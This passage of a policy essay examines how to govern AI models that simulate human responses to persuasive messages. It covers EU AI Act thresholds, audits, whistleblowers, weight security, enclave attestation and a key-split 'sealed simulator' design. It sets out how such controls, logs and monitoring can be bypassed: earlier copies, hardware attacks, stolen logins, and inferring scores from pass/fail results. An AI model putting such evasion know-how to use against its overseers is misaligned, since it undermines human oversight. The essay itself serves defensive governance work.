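Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description is broad enough to include message search.

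Google DeepMind's threshold is narrower because it covers only direct conversations between people and AI. A company could close this gap cheaply. Before each release, it could ask the model to predict the results of unpublished message experiments, much as Ashokkumar's team did with GPT-4, and publish the correlation between its predictions and the actual results.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

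The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

These are strong powers for a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people, close to the 38 additional staff that McNeil reports. They have to supervise companies with thousands of engineers and split their time among manipulation, hacking and biological weapons.

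Outside inspectors also have to know where to look. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Using a model to search for manipulative messages is much harder to detect than a break-in.

### Whether a simulator is covered

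The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, the base model for Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens.

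| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Centaur's fine-tuning | 70 billion | 250 million | 1.05 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |

The figure for Centaur assumes one pass through the data, and it is somewhat high for a single pass because the team trained only an adapter. The true figure can't be much larger, because an A100 chip can do at most about 312 trillion suitable operations per second, or 1.35 × 10²⁰ in five days.

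Someone who modifies another company's model can also become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 70B, Centaur's base model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 20,000 times what was used to turn it into Centaur. The Centaur team therefore doesn't become a provider under this rule. Neither Centaur nor Llama 3.1 70B reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

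OdysSim, the broader simulator from Carnegie Mellon, isn't close either. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on its 10 billion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

Who has duties as a model provider depends on how someone built the simulator:

| How the simulator was built | Who has duties as a model provider | Duty to assess manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, as for Centaur | Meta, for the base model | None, because the base model is below the threshold |
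| Prompting a systemic-risk model | The company that provides that model | Yes, as one of the model's systemic risks |
| Training a small model only to score headlines | Probably nobody, because the model does one narrow task | None |

Meta's duties for Llama 3.1 mainly concern documentation and copyright, and Meta has until August 2027 to meet them because the model came out before August 2025. In none of these cases do the rules for general-purpose models require a separate company that builds the simulator to test it for manipulation, though that company must still obey the GDPR and the bans in Article 5. If a company such as Google built a simulator on its own systemic-risk model, it would have to assess that model, and the AI Office could inspect it.

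The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. Such a designation would be hard to justify for Centaur, and impossible for a headline scorer that isn't general-purpose.

Computing power is a reasonable proxy for a model's general ability, but a poor one for how well a simulator predicts people. The small model that beat Opus 5.5 on the Upworthy headlines owed its advantage to behavioural data, which the threshold doesn't measure. A rule could instead cover anyone with records of how a million people responded to randomised messages. That would include the most capable developers, but also every large website that tests button colours. Lawmakers could narrow the rule to companies that use such records to choose messages about credit, gambling, health or elections, where a hidden search could do the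 most damage.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, gives the dates they have since agreed with the White House:

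- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The auditors have no set deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The White House describes the controls as a way to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check for that without checking for manipulation. The six companies involved also do not include any that specialise in simulators, such as Simile.

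Each company hires its own auditor, which has a reason to be lenient if it depends on that company for next year's contract. The Digital Services Act limits this incentive. Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, and the auditor may not sell them related services in the year before or after, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. However, the platform still picks the auditor. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, so the developer cannot choose or dismiss them.

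OpenAI has gone further than the accord requires in one respect. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, and it lets the assessors talk with employees. Those conversations may be the most valuable part, since an engineer can mention a project that isn't in any document the assessors thought to request.

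The assessors look at how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that only staff can use. These checks are sensible protection against a model that disobeys the company, but they don't address one that does what the company wants, such as ranking 10,000 messages opposing a proposed AI law. An audit can restrain the developer only if it covers the developer's instructions to the model.

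According to the AI Act's preamble, the rules for general-purpose models also don't apply if a developer uses its own model only for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that used a private simulator to manipulate voters could hardly meet the last condition, but the AI Office could enforce the rules only if it found out that the simulator existed.

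Even a thorough audit constrains the developer only if someone else can act on the report, such as a regulator that can restrict the model or a customer whose contract ends after a bad result. Simile's customers could insist on such a clause, though a customer that wants the most effective message has little reason to. Publishing the report can also help, provided the auditor doesn't need the developer's permission. If the report goes only to the board that approved the searches, the board can ignore it.

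### What a whistleblower can add

An employee may know the purpose of a search, which often determines whether a campaign is lawful. She may also know about a second copy of the model or a log that someone switched off. She can report a suspected breach through the AI Office's confidential channel, and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects her when she does. The office can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. It has separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on someone else's model.

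Most of these protections apply only if the employee reports a breach of the law. Using an anonymous model to search for political messages may be legal, in which case a regulator has nothing to enforce. The employee could still go to the press, as Christopher Wylie did over Cambridge Analytica, but with much weaker legal protection.

An employee of a start-up that uses another company's model will usually have to send her report to a national authority instead. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point for the AI Act.

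## Secure hardware and the protection of model weights

An auditor who reads a developer's logs has to trust that the developer kept them honestly. Secure hardware could reduce the need for that trust by making a simulator's weights unreadable except to software that outsiders have checked. AI companies already guard their weights against outsiders in more ordinary ways, but those measures don't protect people from misuse by the company itself.

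### How companies protect weights today

Security specialists usually grade weight protection on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the strongest attack that a company should be able to withstand. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

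| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
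| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nobody has yet shown that a commercial AI company can reach the top level. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to set out what that level requires of data centres, appeared only in 2026.

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed information about its own protections, which it calls ASL-3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says these protections should stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. This definition requires no particular skill,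 so it includes many of the people best placed to copy the weights.

In May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion, which had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that ASL-3 was mainly a response to the risk that many people would get help with biological or chemical weapons. A trick that defeats the chatbot's safeguards would be more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights, and few employees could steal them anyway. This reasoning is much weaker for a simulator, because one employee with one copy can run message searches for a whole campaign.

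Under the policy's current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises its latest risk report, the company says that the exclusion still applies and that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

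For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry go further and restrict every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the right standard for a simulator too, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The recommendations also concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, so they wouldn't apply to a model that was only good at predicting people.

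#### Small models are easier to steal

Some of the usual controls would also work poorly for simulators. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, because its models take up terabytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than two days to copy, which would give the security team time to notice. A 0.6-billion-parameter model like the one trained on Upworthy's headlines takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and could be copied in two minutes. The participants' side of Stanford's 1,052 interviews comes to roughly 40 megabytes of text, which could be copied in four seconds.

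Controls on people matter more when the files are this small. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights. This makes it harder for a dishonest engineer to act alone, but doesn't help if management has told both employees to approve the request. The company's October 2024 plans, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), also included fake weights as bait for intruders and research tools that don't expose the real weights.

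#### Two incidents in October 2026

An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October over a recording device that the company had found in a San Francisco conference room around 30 September. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials say the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

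Later that month, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, but not source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

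Neither company appears to have lost any weights, which suggests that each was right to protect them with its strongest defences. But a breach of a simulator company's ordinary office systems could do nearly as much damage as the theft of its weights if the company stored interview transcripts or customers' draft messages there.

### How an enclave works

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But to run the model, a computer has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where whoever administers the machine can normally read them. This is a problem for any developer that rents computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay on an earlier version of the policy, points out that a promise to stop corporate spies has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host Anthropic's models.

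An enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip. It encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, so an administrator who reads the memory finds only scrambled data.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a *measurement* of the software inside. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.
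3. An outsider who wants to check the enclave sends it a random number. The chip returns a signed statement with the measurement, the random number, which proves that the statement is new, and a public key. Only the enclave has the matching private key.
4. The outsider uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that a genuine chip signed the statement, then compares the measurement with that of software she trusts.
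5. If everything matches, she encrypts a secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. The secret might be the key to a model's weights.

Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the web page of a research meeting on verifying AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support it.

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs) as well as an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely used GPU with a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU produces its own attestation, exchanges encrypted data with the enclave on the main processor, and blocks other software on the machine from reading its memory. This usually slows the model only slightly. Irregular and Anthropic have published a joint design for running models this way, meant to protect both the developer's weights and the user's data.

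An outsider can use attestation to check which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved code lets users rank 10,000 frightening messages, the chip will correctly confirm that this code is running. Someone competent therefore has to read the code before approving its measurement.

#### Proof without trusting the chip

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that this costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally.

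That is too much for most chatbots but might be acceptable for a small simulator. If the same overhead applied to a model with 0.6 billion parameters, each proved answer would take about as much computing as an ordinary answer from a model with 42 to 57 billion. The proofs would let an auditor confirm that the scores in a log came from the simulator she had tested. But they wouldn't hide the weights from the company that runs the model or reveal answers that the company chose not to log, so a developer that wants to limit its own use of the model still needs something like an enclave.

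### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has tried to bind itself in this way on a large scale. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The service is meant to prevent Apple's own staff from reading these requests, and its published design relies on three main measures.

Engineers have no privileged access to a running server, even during an outage. Its software has no remote login or general debugging tools, and only a fixed set of technical logs can leave the machine. The server deletes a user's data after answering.

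Apple also publishes the software image for every version it runs so that outside researchers can examine it. It adds each version's measurement to a public log in which any edit can be detected.

Finally, the iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers with attested, publicly listed software can read it. If Apple installed a version that saved users' questions without listing it, iPhones would not send it any requests, but if Apple did list it, researchers could find the change. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

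Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the servers' chips, certifies their keys and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. Researchers receive most of the server software as compiled code, which takes much longer to understand than source code, and users depend on someone doing that work. An outside observer is present when Apple inspects its servers for tampering, but users can't repeat the inspection. These measures make it much riskier for Apple to break its promise secretly, though they can't make it impossible.

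The design works because the iPhone can withhold something an attacker needs. A person who receives a manipulative message can't do this, because the sender needs nothing from her to run the search. A simulator built along the same lines would need someone else to withhold something on her behalf, most obviously the key to the weights.

### A sealed simulator

Suppose a company has trained a simulator on private records of how people responded to real messages, the kind of model that it makes most sense to withhold. It could seal the simulator like this:

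1. The company encrypts the weights and splits the key into five shares. It gives one share each to five institutions, such as a university, a consumer group and a data-protection authority, and deletes the original key.
2. When the service starts, each institution's server checks the enclave's attestation. If the software matches the version that the institution approved, its server sends the share to the enclave.
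3. With any three shares, the enclave rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
4. When a user sends a query, the code checks it against a published policy. The policy might restrict who may ask, which groups they may simulate, how many messages they may test and how detailed the answers are.
5. The enclave sends a record of the query and the answer to an outside body. It releases the answer to the user only after receiving a signed receipt.

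#### Splitting the key

The standard method for splitting a key is Shamir's secret sharing, which dates from 1979. In the simplest version, any two of three holders can rebuild the key. The company draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require *t* holders, the company replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1:

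f(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

*K* is the key, the other coefficients are random, and holder *i* receives f(*i*). In practice, the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, so fewer than *t* shares give no information about *K*.

Splitting the key makes improper release much less likely if the institutions fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of giving up its share improperly because of a bribe, a hack or political pressure. The chance that at least three of the five do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key holder. This calculation doesn't hold if the five depend on the same funder, because their failures are then not independent. The service keeps working if two institutions are offline, while any three can stop it by refusing to release their shares the next time it starts.

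#### Keeping the log honest

The policy's settings have to be part of the measured software, as an error at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off the filters against biological misuse for about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on the company's models. It also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged, according to the blog post on its August risk report. In a sealed simulator, changing such a setting would change the measurement, and the institutions' servers would withhold their shares.

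The outside body should also keep the count of each user's queries. Otherwise, the operator could restore an old backup and reset the count.

### What each actor could still do

| Actor | What the seal prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Using a stolen copy of the encrypted weights | Stealing a customer's login, or the training data if the company stores them elsewhere |
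| Customer or approved user | Copying the model, exceeding the quota, hiding queries from the log | Message search within the policy |
| Insider | Reading the weights or running an unlogged query | Slipping a flaw into the code that reviewers miss |
| Developer | Quietly changing the policy or the log | Using an earlier copy, retraining, or attacking hardware that it owns |
| Government | Getting the weights through an order to the developer alone | Compelling three key holders, or ordering the developer to build another simulator |

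The seal would do most to stop thieves and insiders, but stolen logins are also a realistic danger. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its service, and could query an unreleased model for about two weeks without needing the weights. A log would record such queries under the name of the customer whose login the thief used, so the outside body would need to ask customers whether they recognise the queries recorded under their names.

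For the developer, the seal is only as good as its weakest assumption.

#### The owner of the machine

Chip makers don't promise that an enclave will withstand every attack by the machine's owner. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the declared protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat widely used enclaves.

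This matters more for a sealed simulator than for most uses of enclaves, because the simulator's designers have to consider that the owner may be the attacker. A bank that rents a confidential server mainly wants protection from the cloud company's staff, who have little reason to attack the hardware.

The remedy is to put the machines in a data centre that the developer doesn't control and let the operator refuse it physical access, so that the developer would need an accomplice to reach them. The key holders should also accept attestations only from individual chips on a list of inspected machines, because a genuine chip on the developer's own premises would otherwise pass the same test.

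#### Earlier copies and retraining

An attestation describes one machine at one time, so it can't show that no other copy of the model exists. A developer that encrypts a finished model could have saved another copy beforehand.

Sealing the model from the start of training would close this gap. The training code would run in an enclave, create the key, distribute its shares and let only encrypted weights leave. Doing this for a leading chatbot would mean running thousands of chips in confidential mode for months, but it looks feasible for a simulator that takes as little compute to train as Centaur. The researchers could no longer freely inspect and repair the model while it trains, so they would probably want to develop their methods on harmless data first.

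But a developer that still has the records can cheaply train a second copy outside the enclave, so someone else has to hold the data too and release them only to approved training code. A company that interviews volunteers could use an arrangement much like Apple's. The volunteer's phone would check the attestation and encrypt her answers for the enclave, so the company would never have a readable transcript. If the law allowed the company to keep using the data, it could still train new versions with the key holders' approval.

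This doesn't work well for a social media platform. The platform has to know what its users click to run its service, and it collects new records every day. A custodian could take charge of its old experiments, but nothing technical would stop the platform from running new ones. The strongest simulators may therefore belong to the companies whose records are hardest to seal, and a regulator would need legal powers to inspect how they use those records.

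Knowledge is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an outsider can pick up some technical insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. If a developer learns from its sealed simulator which features of a message work, it can apply that lesson without the model.

#### What a pass or fail gives away

Returning only "pass" or "fail" instead of the simulator's exact scores barely hinders message search.

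Suppose a message passes if its score is in the top share *q* of all candidates. A user submits messages until one passes, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average. Under the same assumptions as the earlier gain formula, the expected gain over an average message is:

gain = ρ × σ × φ(*c*) ÷ *q*

Here *c* is the pass mark in standard deviations above the average score, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. As before, ρ is the simulator's accuracy and σ is how much the messages' true effects vary.

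| Share of messages that pass | Average number of attempts | Gain with pass or fail | Gain from the best of that many messages with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.80ρσ | 0.56ρσ |
| 10% | 10 | 1.75ρσ | 1.54ρσ |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67ρσ | 2.51ρσ |

For the same average number of attempts, a user who sees only pass or fail does slightly better than one who sees full scores. This is because the user with full scores tests a fixed number of messages and takes the best, even if none is very good, while the user with pass or fail continues until a message passes. A strict quota would remove some of this advantage. Returning only which of two messages is better reveals even more, since a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 messages in 99 comparisons.

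Using the simulator as a safety check could still help manipulators. If an enclave failed the 1% of messages predicted to change people's behaviour most, a manipulator would choose those messages. The check would work only if senders needed a signed pass to reach people, for example because a platform refused to carry advertisements without one. Even then, senders would look for messages just below the limit and could email the ones that failed.

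Lower query limits would help only a little, as with Stanford's agent bank. A more promising rule would have the outside body publish every draft in the log, with the sender's name, a few months after the search. A health agency would have little to fear from this, but a lender might not want the public to see which messages it had tested on people in debt. Some honest users would object to revealing unfinished work. The delay would have to be long enough not to ruin a legitimate campaign, but short enough that the drafts still mattered when they were published.

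#### Independent key holders

Once a simulator is sealed, a government can no longer get the weights just by ordering the developer to hand them over. It needs three key holders, so the institutions holding the keys should be spread across countries, with no more than two under the same government. A foreign court might still cooperate with a request, but people outside the government's control would at least learn of it.

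The government may respond by forbidding a developer to offer a sealed simulator, or by ordering it to train an unsealed one. In a similar case, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for iCloud backups from British users in February 2025 after, according to press reports, the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access. An order to train an unsealed simulator would fail only if the developer couldn't get the data, which is another reason to store the data elsewhere.

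Key holders also need the time and skill to review software updates. Each security update changes the software's measurement, so they must approve it, sometimes within hours. An institution that can't review code that quickly will either leave the service vulnerable or approve whatever the developer sends. It could hire an outside auditor of the kind that inspects models, and the developer could pay into a common fund so that no institution depended directly on the developer for money. The institutions should also choose their own successors, because a developer that can replace three of them effectively regains control of the key.
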